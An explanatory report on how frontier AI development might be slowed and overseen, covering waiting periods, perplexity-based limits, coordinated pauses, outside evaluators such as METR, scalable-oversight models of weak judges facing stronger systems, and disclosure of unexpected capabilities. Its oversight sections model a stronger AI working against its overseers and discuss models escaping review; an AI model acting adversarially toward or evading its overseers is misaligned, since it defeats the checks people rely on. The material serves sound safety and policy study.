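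The formula assumes that all work on the successor stops during the wait, but staff can continue with older models. If an older model works half as fast as the new one, then during a 90-day wait it can do 45 days' worth of a job that would take the new model 60 days. The new model then needs only 15 days to finish, so a generation takes 105 days instead of 150, and there are 3.5 generations a year instead of 2.4. If the new model could do the whole job in 10 days, the older one would finish it in 20, well within the wait. The rule would still delay when each model's improvements feed back into research, but new models could appear much more often than the table shows.

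The formula also counts generations without measuring how much better each one is. A company could save up improvements for fewer, larger steps, or keep each step too small to count as "much more capable". Better tools can raise a model's abilities without producing a new generation. Anyone who has stolen the weights can start using them for research on the first day.

A slower pace only helps if people learn enough during the wait. A single METR time-horizon evaluation could use up an entire 14-day wait, leaving no time to investigate a surprising result. A wait of 60 to 90 days would give people time to repeat tests and try to find out why a model behaved as it did. The power to extend the wait is as important as its initial length, because nobody can know in advance how long it will take to understand an unexpected ability.

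Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who objects that the plan includes no check on the officials who could stop a model. He also expects that rules only rich companies can afford to follow will protect those companies from competition. Amodei's proposal would partly address this second concern by exempting smaller developers, but they would come under the rules as soon as they reached the frontier.

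### A shared limit based on perplexity

A waiting period delays every developer by the same number of days, however capable its models are. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit on capability itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that developers should compare their models by *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before.

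A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. For a text of *N* tokens, the calculation takes the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the logarithms:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower values mean better predictions. Developers already track log-perplexity, also called *cross-entropy loss*, during pretraining.

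Small improvements in prediction can accompany large changes in what a model can do. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) summarises figures that Pachocki published for OpenAI's models. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. The company expects further major abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent at 0.76, and would be about 50 percent in the range where OpenAI expects the next abilities.

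Under the proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which people or programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. After reaching it, developers could move to the next limit. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports Pachocki's warning that AI-driven research could produce rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027.

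Developers can measure perplexity throughout pretraining without designing new tasks, so using it as a trigger lets them see a limit coming and stop before they reach it. Du and colleagues' findings on prediction error and emergent abilities give this approach some support. Perplexity also captures gains from better training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes someone at METR who prefers perplexity for that reason.

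Its biggest weakness is that it measures only pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models more capable without lowering their perplexity. The jump that Epoch AI found with the first reasoning models might therefore not have shown up in this measure. A developer could stop pretraining at the agreed limit and keep making the model more dangerous through reinforcement learning, better tools and more computation.

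Comparing companies is also difficult. Their models learn from different data and divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average error per token even if two models predict the same text equally well. Measuring the error per character would solve the token problem, but the companies would still need a common test text that none of their models had seen. OpenAI's figures come from its private code, so outsiders cannot check them. A developer that wanted to stay within a limit could choose test text that its model predicts poorly.

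Even with a perfect measure, the agreement would still need a milestone and someone to verify it. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Pachocki's proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Perplexity would work better as one of several triggers, alongside direct tests of dangerous abilities on the finished system. Pachocki himself refers to limits based on "perplexity and other measurements".

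### Pausing together

Direct tests are the basis of an older proposal. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, describe a scheme in which developers respond together when one of them finds a dangerous ability:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers receive notice of the discovery and pause related work.
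4. The developers analyse the ability and put precautions in place.
5. They resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett consider four ways to organise a pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, hire the same auditor and accept its results, or be required to pause by law. A voluntary pause is the easiest to start but also to abandon. A shared auditor could compare models from different companies and notify the companies without passing on every technical detail, which matters because developers who learn that a rival's model has a certain ability may be encouraged to look for it in their own.

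Competition law is a serious obstacle because an agreement among competitors to hold back products can look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Altman discussed a coordinated voluntary pause with OpenAI's staff the same month, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. By the end of November, OpenAI was calling for common standards so that careful companies would not lose out to faster ones. Webtekno notes, however, that Altman and Brockman proposed no way to enforce them.

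### Can outsiders tell that a hold is real?

A coordinated pause requires each company to know that the others have stopped, but the public could not independently confirm any of the holds of 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this objection to Anthropic's six-week delay. No outsider saw the original November date, none will see when pretraining starts, and Anthropic decides for itself when it has done enough safety work. Meanwhile, it kept selling new products and released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

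There is some evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The critic at Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule changed in some way. The prospectus is evidence that a delay occurred, but it doesn't show whether the company used the time well.

The safety exemption is harder to check. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities research. The same experiment can serve both, since a method that stops a model from cheating on its tasks may also make it better at those tasks. Removing the exemption would defeat the purpose of the hold, because people need to use the model to study it. It would be better to have someone outside the company check how staff use the model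 during the wait.

Amodei proposes *embedded evaluators*, outside reviewers with nearly the same access as employees, and calls them the key step for verifying promises about pace. What they can verify depends on the terms of their access. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports that Anthropic did not let METR, which studied the company in November, assess how it divided its computing power between capabilities research and safety research. An evaluator would need much the same information to tell whether the company was keeping to its exemption.

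### Rivals, and the case for a full stop

Even an honest hold may achieve little if other developers carry on. In June, Anthropic said that a worldwide slowdown would probably be good but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development*. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing for its delay.

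A company that stops can fall well behind its competitors. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that six weeks is substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled in a year, as METR estimated, a six-week delay now gives up as much progress as a 12-week delay would have a year ago.

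A company that pauses work on a model directly reduces the risk that the model will escape or attack someone, whatever rival companies do. But if the danger is that some company will build an uncontrollable system, one company's pause may only change which company does it. Preventing such a system from being built requires an agreement or a law, and governments have shown little enthusiasm for a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called it a "Cold War playbook".

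Other critics think these holds are far too short. Calls for a longer hold date back to at least 2023, when an open letter asked all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* notes that neither Amodei nor Altman signed it. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense then, because models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks researchers could now use an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly.

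In the November essay, Amodei still opposes stopping altogether, for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz replies that the first reason applies to a pause by the United States or Anthropic alone, and asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If Amodei would not, his case rests on the other two reasons.

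Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how he would find out if he were wrong. This is also a problem for the promise to stop. Anthropic could make that promise more credible by naming in advance the findings that would change its mind and giving outsiders enough access to look for them.

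## Who reviews the system, and whether they can judge it

A developer that holds a system back still has to decide whether the system is safe, and it has commercial reasons to decide quickly and favourably. Outside reviewers have fewer such reasons, but they depend on the developer for access, and usually nobody has to act on their conclusions. Any reviewer, inside or outside, may also have to check work that the system does better than they can.

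### What each reviewer can see and stop

| Reviewer | What they see | Whom they answer to | What they can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Internal safety board** | Potentially everything the company holds | Executives or directors | A release, if the directors have given the board that power |
| **Government institute** | Models that the developer agrees to submit | The government | Nothing on its own authority |
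| **Licensed auditor** | Whatever its contract or a law covers | The authority that licenses it and the client that pays it | Its own approval, which matters only if someone requires it |
| **Embedded evaluator** | Internal tools, documents and staff | Its own organisation | Nothing, but it can publish |

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership decides. A board committee oversees that decision, and OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a launch over safety concerns. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic has a responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish. He is also one of the company's founders.

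An outsider can learn a lot from staff disagreements with a company's official position. When METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risks in 2025, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of a critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. With a draft like that, a reviewer can check whether management ignored the objections.

The UK's AISI has a US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Department of Commerce. Both governments set up their institutes to test models by agreement with developers, not to license models. The institutes can sometimes test versions that the public never gets, as AISI did when it switched off the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's models. If a developer ignores a warning, the institute can tell its government but cannot stop the release.

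Much like an accountant, a licensed auditor would answer to a public authority that could withdraw its licence for careless work, but it would also want its clients to hire it again. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The agreement is voluntary, so an unfavourable evaluation does not oblige a company to do anything.

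Embedded evaluators have the closest view of any outsiders. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may remove only certain information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR may say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

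METR is the only evaluator at the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level see less but may also publish freely. Those at the lowest, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Unlike a bank regulator, which can order a bank to change its conduct, METR can only report what it finds.

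Outside reviewers need much less cooperation from a developer that has published its model's weights. In its *Featured Research*, METR lists evaluations it carried out, with no company involvement, on two families of Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had been studying Anthropic for two months when the company announced the embedded team. METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October on a separate project, and published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether some bottleneck would soon end it.

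Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's review team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and studied Anthropic's internal records, including test scores for unreleased models, computing power used in training, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data, so the review was partly AI-assisted.

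The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had before.

Unreleased models noticeably changed this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, called Models 2, 3 and 4 in the study, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier published an acceleration estimate of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. Someone who knew only the public models would have found it harder to tell a lasting change in the trend from a one-off jump.

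The 1.9 figure has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that other assumptions about the test tasks' difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Slow progress before late 2025 could also make the later rate look more impressive than it was.

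METR also used the other evidence to reach its overall conclusion. Most of the team judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, where someone can state the goal clearly and grade the result. METR is less sure how far the improvement extends to open-ended work.

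A company that reviews its models every six months has to cover 7.8 months of progress at the old pace in each review if the true factor is 1.3, 12 months if it is 2, and 18 months if it is 3. A review schedule that was adequate in 2025 could now be far too slow, even if METR's central estimate is somewhat high.

### How much of the speed came from AI

METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress to AI, and called that estimate very uncertain. The figure applies only to the increase in speed, so if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would still be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

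METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much credit AI deserved. Brinsa describes one researcher who said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

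In informal Slack polls, the company's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these polls very little weight. People answered with emoji reactions, and a researcher who prepares an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait weeks for a training run. Although the polls show that staff find the models useful, they cannot establish how quickly the company as a whole is advancing.

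Models helped mostly by assisting researchers rather than doing research alone, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. METR found no serious bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident that it had found them all.

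### What METR could not examine or publish

METR worked from records and interviews. According to Brinsa, it neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it could not check their scores by running its own tests. AISI, by contrast, had access to the models it assessed in its cyber tests and measured what they could do. A reviewer with both the records and the model can check whether they match.

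Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. Anthropic also kept METR from assessing how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety research. Its control over publication was much broader, because the terms of the study allowed it to redact anything not already public.

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including parts of the bottleneck analysis. METR kept the right to state its main conclusions, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say which conclusions depended on the redacted material. It acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

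ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. He argued that a full explanation of the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster." He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

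In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but preferred a heavily redacted report to none. He suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. Brinsa mainly complains that outsiders learn so little, so late, about models that are already helping to build their successors.

McCandlish's argument about other developers is a good reason not to publish the details, since a guide to faster AI research would defeat the purpose of a slowdown. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the details from a second expert reviewer bound by confidentiality. AISI, for example, could read the full report and say whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions, without telling rivals how Anthropic achieved the speedup.

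The terms for the embedded team are narrower and may prevent a repeat of this problem. But if Anthropic interprets "model architecture details" to include any technical reason for faster progress, the embedded evaluators could face many of the same redactions.

### What the review found in the company's own report

Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

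In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-driven research. METR also said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

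This was METR's second objection to Anthropic's reasoning on the subject that year. In May, METR (2026) had found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly designed questions. Both reviews gave outsiders information they could not have obtained themselves, but METR had no power under either review to declare that Anthropic had crossed a threshold or to make it add safeguards.

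### A contest between a weaker judge and a stronger system

Even a reviewer with full access and freedom to publish may struggle to understand a system more capable than they are. Sometimes this does not matter, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A mathematician can follow a proof they would never have discovered, and a simple program can verify every step if the proof is written in a formal language. Nobody has a similar shortcut for deciding whether a new training method is safe, or whether a huge codebase contains a serious flaw.

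*Scalable oversight* is the attempt to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, usually with help from other AI systems. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) model it as a game that the overseer wins by reaching the right judgment and the stronger system wins otherwise. The game makes the pessimistic assumption that the stronger system is working against the overseer. A real system may be trying to help, but a safety review has to allow for one that is not.

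The model borrows the Elo scale, which chess organisations use to rate players. If the stronger side's rating is *G* points higher, the weaker side's expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(G/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. When the gap is 400 points, the power of ten is 10, so the weaker side's expected score is 1/11, or about 9 percent. It is 24 percent at a gap of 200 points and 1 percent at 800. These figures assume an even game, in which two equally skilled players would each expect 50 percent whichever role they took.

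An overseer and the system it oversees rarely have equal chances of success. The overseer may have an advantage because it can demand evidence or take more time, or a disadvantage because it has to find one flaw among thousands of possibilities. Greater general ability also helps more in some oversight games than in others. Engels and colleagues therefore compare each model's general rating with separate ratings for how well it oversees and how well it resists oversight in a particular game.

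The slope of that relationship is the number of points a model gains in the game for each point of general ability. If the slope is the same for both sides and neither role has an advantage, then at a slope of 0.5, an overseer 400 points behind in general ability is 200 points behind in the game and wins 24 percent of the time. At a slope of 1.5, the same overseer is 600 points behind in the game and wins 3 percent of the time. The relationship flattens for models too weak to play the game and for models so strong that further ability makes no difference.

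A reviewer who can judge a system on one task therefore may not be able to judge it on another. They might easily catch its mistakes in arithmetic, where each step can be checked, but miss serious mistakes in its advice on strategy. The gap in general ability between the reviewer and the system is only a rough guide to whether the reviewer can judge its work on a given task.

### Chains of overseers

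If one overseer is too weak to judge an AI system, a series of overseers might do it in smaller steps. People check a modest AI system and, once they trust it, use it to check a stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. If any overseer approves a system it should have rejected, that system becomes the next overseer, and all later checks are unreliable.

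A simplified version of their model shows when this helps. Suppose a gap of *G* points is divided equally among *n* links, the overseer has an advantage worth *A* points at every link, and the links succeed or fail independently. The chance that every link succeeds is

chance of success = [1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − A)/400))]^n

If the overseer has no advantage, adding links to the chain of oversight lowers its chance of success. With a gap of 800 points, a single link succeeds 1 percent of the time, and a chain of four only 0.3 percent. Each link in the chain is easier than the original task, but all four must succeed.

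The next table uses the same gap and gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, enough to win 91 percent of the time against a system of equal ability.

| Number of links | Gap at each link | Chance that one link succeeds | Chance that the chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 points | 9 percent | 9 percent |
| 2 | 400 points | 50 percent | 25 percent |
| 4 | 200 points | 76 percent | 33 percent |
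| 8 | 100 points | 85 percent | 27 percent |

The first few links help a lot because they reduce each gap to a size the overseer can manage. After four, each extra link adds more risk of failure than it removes, and even the best chain in the table fails two times out of three. No link here can succeed more than 91 percent of the time, however small the gap, so a long enough chain will almost certainly fail somewhere.

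Engels and colleagues measured how language models performed in four games and used the results to calculate how often nested oversight would succeed. For a system 400 points above the initial overseer, the success rate was 51.7 percent in Debate, in which models argue before a judge, and 13.5 percent in Mafia, in which players try to identify a hidden opponent through conversation. It was 10.0 percent for finding a flaw that another model had deliberately put into code, and 9.4 percent in a simulated war game. All four rates were lower for stronger systems.

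These games are much simpler than a real review, and people might later catch a mistake that the chain had missed, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to how often AISI or METR would be wrong. The large difference between Debate and the other games is more useful because it suggests that the design of a review can partly compensate for a weaker judge.

### Debate and AI-assisted review

In a debate, two capable systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge chooses between them. If a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, the judge may recognise the better argument even if it could not solve the problem alone.

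Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate helps judges who have less information than the systems they judge in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two language models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it, with supporting quotations. The judges could not read the story. Human judges chose the correct answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate, and weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 percent. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, which suggests that persuasive skill helped the correct side more than the incorrect one.

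The judges in that experiment were able to answer most of the questions themselves but hadn't been given the story. Quoting a story also settles many disputes about what it contains. Reviewers of a highly capable system, however, may have every document and still not understand the argument.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiments to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate consistently worked better than a single adviser randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not reliably improve on letting the judge answer alone. The first experiment's large gains may therefore not carry over to the cases where a reviewer most needs help.

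AI can also help by pointing out possible errors and leaving the decision to a person. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to criticise code. For mistakes that occurred naturally in AI-written code, people preferred its criticisms to those of human reviewers 63 percent of the time. The model also reported some bugs that did not exist. People working with it found about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false reports, which is a good reason to keep a person involved as long as that person can still recognise a false report.

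All three experiments used models that are now old, but Anthropic tried a form of AI-assisted review on its August risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the company gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, then asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out what the company knew, or redacted too much of it. The review took 24 minutes, and the model began by noting its conflict of interest as a Claude model assessing Anthropic.

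Few human reviewers could search so much material in a week, and none could do it in 24 minutes. But METR found three months later that the published report had understated the acceleration, which is the kind of fault Claude was supposed to look for. A fast AI reviewer is most useful for finding passages that people should examine. It cannot provide independent assurance about its own developer, and Claude's judgement that Claude models are trustworthy is very weak evidence that they are.

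### When the system exceeds the plan

A developer has to choose its reviewers, tools and schedule before it knows exactly what a new model can do, so it plans for the capability it expects. If the model turns out to be stronger, the review is weakest when the developer most needs it.

The chain calculation shows roughly how large this effect can be. Suppose a developer expects its new system to be 400 points above its human reviewers, and the overseer at each link has an advantage worth 400 points. The developer places one trusted AI overseer halfway, at 200 points. Each of the two links then has a 76 percent chance of success, and the whole chain has a 58 percent chance.

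If the system is actually 800 points above the reviewers, the first link works as well as before, because the trusted overseer hasn't changed. But the second link has to cover 600 points instead of 200, so its chance of success falls from 76 to 24 percent, and the chance for the whole chain falls to 18 percent. Four evenly spaced links would raise that to 33 percent, but the developer would first need to know that it had underestimated the system, and to build and check two more overseers.

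A review plan should state the highest capability level it is valid for. If tests show that the model exceeds that level, reviewers should treat any earlier approval as out of date and ask for more time, stronger tools or a longer hold. A reviewer who discovers halfway through that the system is too capable for the planned tests should be able to report that they cannot judge it yet, and the developer should not be able to count that report as a pass.

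If a developer discovers in October that a model is much stronger than its July tests indicated, every customer using a copy has been relying on a review designed for a weaker system. The developer can repeat the review on the weights it holds, but it will learn little about copies that other people have retrained or connected to new tools. Reviewers would have to examine those copies separately, and they may not know who is running them.

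## Disclosure and public discussion of an unexpected capability

When a developer finds that a model can do more than expected, people outside the company may be able to reduce the danger. Software makers can fix flaws that the model would exploit, and rival developers can check whether their own models have the same ability. But anyone who learns of a dangerous ability might leak the information or misuse the ability, so the developer has to decide whom to tell first and how much to tell them.

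| Recipient | What they can do | What they need to know | Risk of telling them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer's safety and security staff** | Restrict and secure the model | Everything | Managers may press them to keep quiet |
| **Government** | Repeat the tests and alert the right agencies | Test results and, in confidence, how the developer built the model | Trade secrets may leak |
| **Defenders, such as software maintainers** | Fix weaknesses before attackers find them | The weakness in their own system | A leak shows attackers where to look |
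| **Rival developers** | Test their own models and improve safeguards | What the ability is and how to test for it | They may try to build it |
| **Independent experts** | Check the developer's claims | Test methods and results | More people have to keep the secret |
| **The public** | Take precautions and question the developer | That the ability exists, and how serious it is | Criminals also learn that it exists |

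The order in the table roughly follows two proposals from 2024, one for routine reporting by developers and one for urgent warnings.

### Routine reports between developers and governments

Most databases of AI incidents record harm that has already happened. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, want developers to report dangerous abilities and near misses as well. Their framework has four steps:

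1. The developer documents how it built and uses the model, what risks it has found, and what it is doing about them.
2. It sends all of this to the government. Participating rivals and independent experts receive only the information about risks and safeguards.
3. Officials consult the experts, ask for more detail or run further tests, and decide how to respond.
4. The other developers test their own models for the same risk and update their safeguards.

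If a model learned to break into computers, for example, rival developers would hear about the ability, but only the government would learn which training data and data centres the developer had used. Developers would receive reports only if they also contributed them, which would give them a reason to join.

A company that reports an alarming ability may give away trade secrets, harm its reputation or create evidence for a lawsuit against it. A duty to hand over test results could also discourage thorough testing. Kolt and colleagues suggest legal protection for companies that report in good faith and penalties for false reports. They also suggest removing the developer's name from reports shared with rivals, though rivals might identify the developer from the tests.

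Safety information is hard to separate from commercial information, just as safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research. The framework also does not specify whether developers should report at a set time before release or when a model reaches a certain level of ability. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, proposes that developers share early signs of a dangerous capability as soon as they identify them, before deployment. This rule suits unexpected capabilities better, because a deadline tied to release would never apply to a model that the developer uses only internally.

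### Urgent warnings modelled on software flaws

People who find flaws in software already have a routine of telling the maintainer privately, allowing time for a fix, and then publishing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the convention is to publish 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a fix becomes available if the maintainer produces one sooner.

O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, adapted this routine to AI after interviewing 66 experts. "Dual-use" here means that an ability could cause serious harm but may also help defenders. The process has three roles: *finders* discover the ability, a *coordinator* receives and sorts the reports, and *defenders* act on them. An imagined case shows how it would work in the United States:

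1. A developer finds, partway through training, that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure.
2. It reports this privately to a government coordinator.
3. The coordinator alerts CISA, the US cyber defence agency, which confirms the result and informs the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the developer tightens security around the model.
4. Government agencies and the developer use the model to find weaknesses in infrastructure so that operators can fix them.
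5. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and attacks, but with little effect.

In a related policy memo, *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee proposed that Congress give the coordinator's job to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce.

The plan gives defenders time only if attackers do not know about the ability or cannot access a model that has it. A developer that keeps tight control of its model can therefore announce the ability and still protect people. If the weights are already public, secrecy is the only protection left, and it ends as soon as someone else discovers the ability.

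Unlike a software patch, which removes the danger once users install it, a fix to one model does not stop other developers from building the same ability. Defenders can prepare only until a less careful developer catches up, and nobody knows in advance when that will happen. The time may be short, since AISI found that open-weight models match the cyber performance that frontier models had about four months earlier.

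Biological risks are even harder to manage. O'Brien and colleagues describe a second case in which someone makes an open-source biological design tool more useful for designing pathogens. Governments cannot recall the tool, so they track its progress and gradually develop countermeasures. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, notes that government and industry have no established channel for sharing warnings about such risks.

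Outsiders will discover many problems after release. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes legal protection and rewards for them, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass their reports to everyone affected. The centre would be particularly useful once copies exist, because a warning sent only to the original developer may never reach the companies that run modified versions.

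### GPT-2: releasing a model in stages

OpenAI tried a more public approach in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. The company feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so at first it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. It also invited debate about how developers should release such models. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

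OpenAI and its research partners used the nine months to study the risks. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95 percent of the full model's output, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

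This doesn't prove that the staged release prevented misuse, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to help propagandists much. The delay also didn't stop two computer science graduates from publishing their own version of the full model in August, three months before OpenAI released the original. OpenAI could have stopped at any stage if the evidence had been worse, but it could not have recalled the versions it had already published.

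### Mythos Preview: giving defenders a head start

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had not trained the model on security tasks, and its security skills came from general training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. The model had found thousands of apparently serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

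Anthropic publicly disclosed the ability and described a few flaws that maintainers had fixed, such as the one in OpenBSD. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) reports that more than 40 organisations were to have access, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also scanned open-source software itself and reported flaws privately to the maintainers. Willison, an independent developer, supported the restriction in a response published on launch day, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

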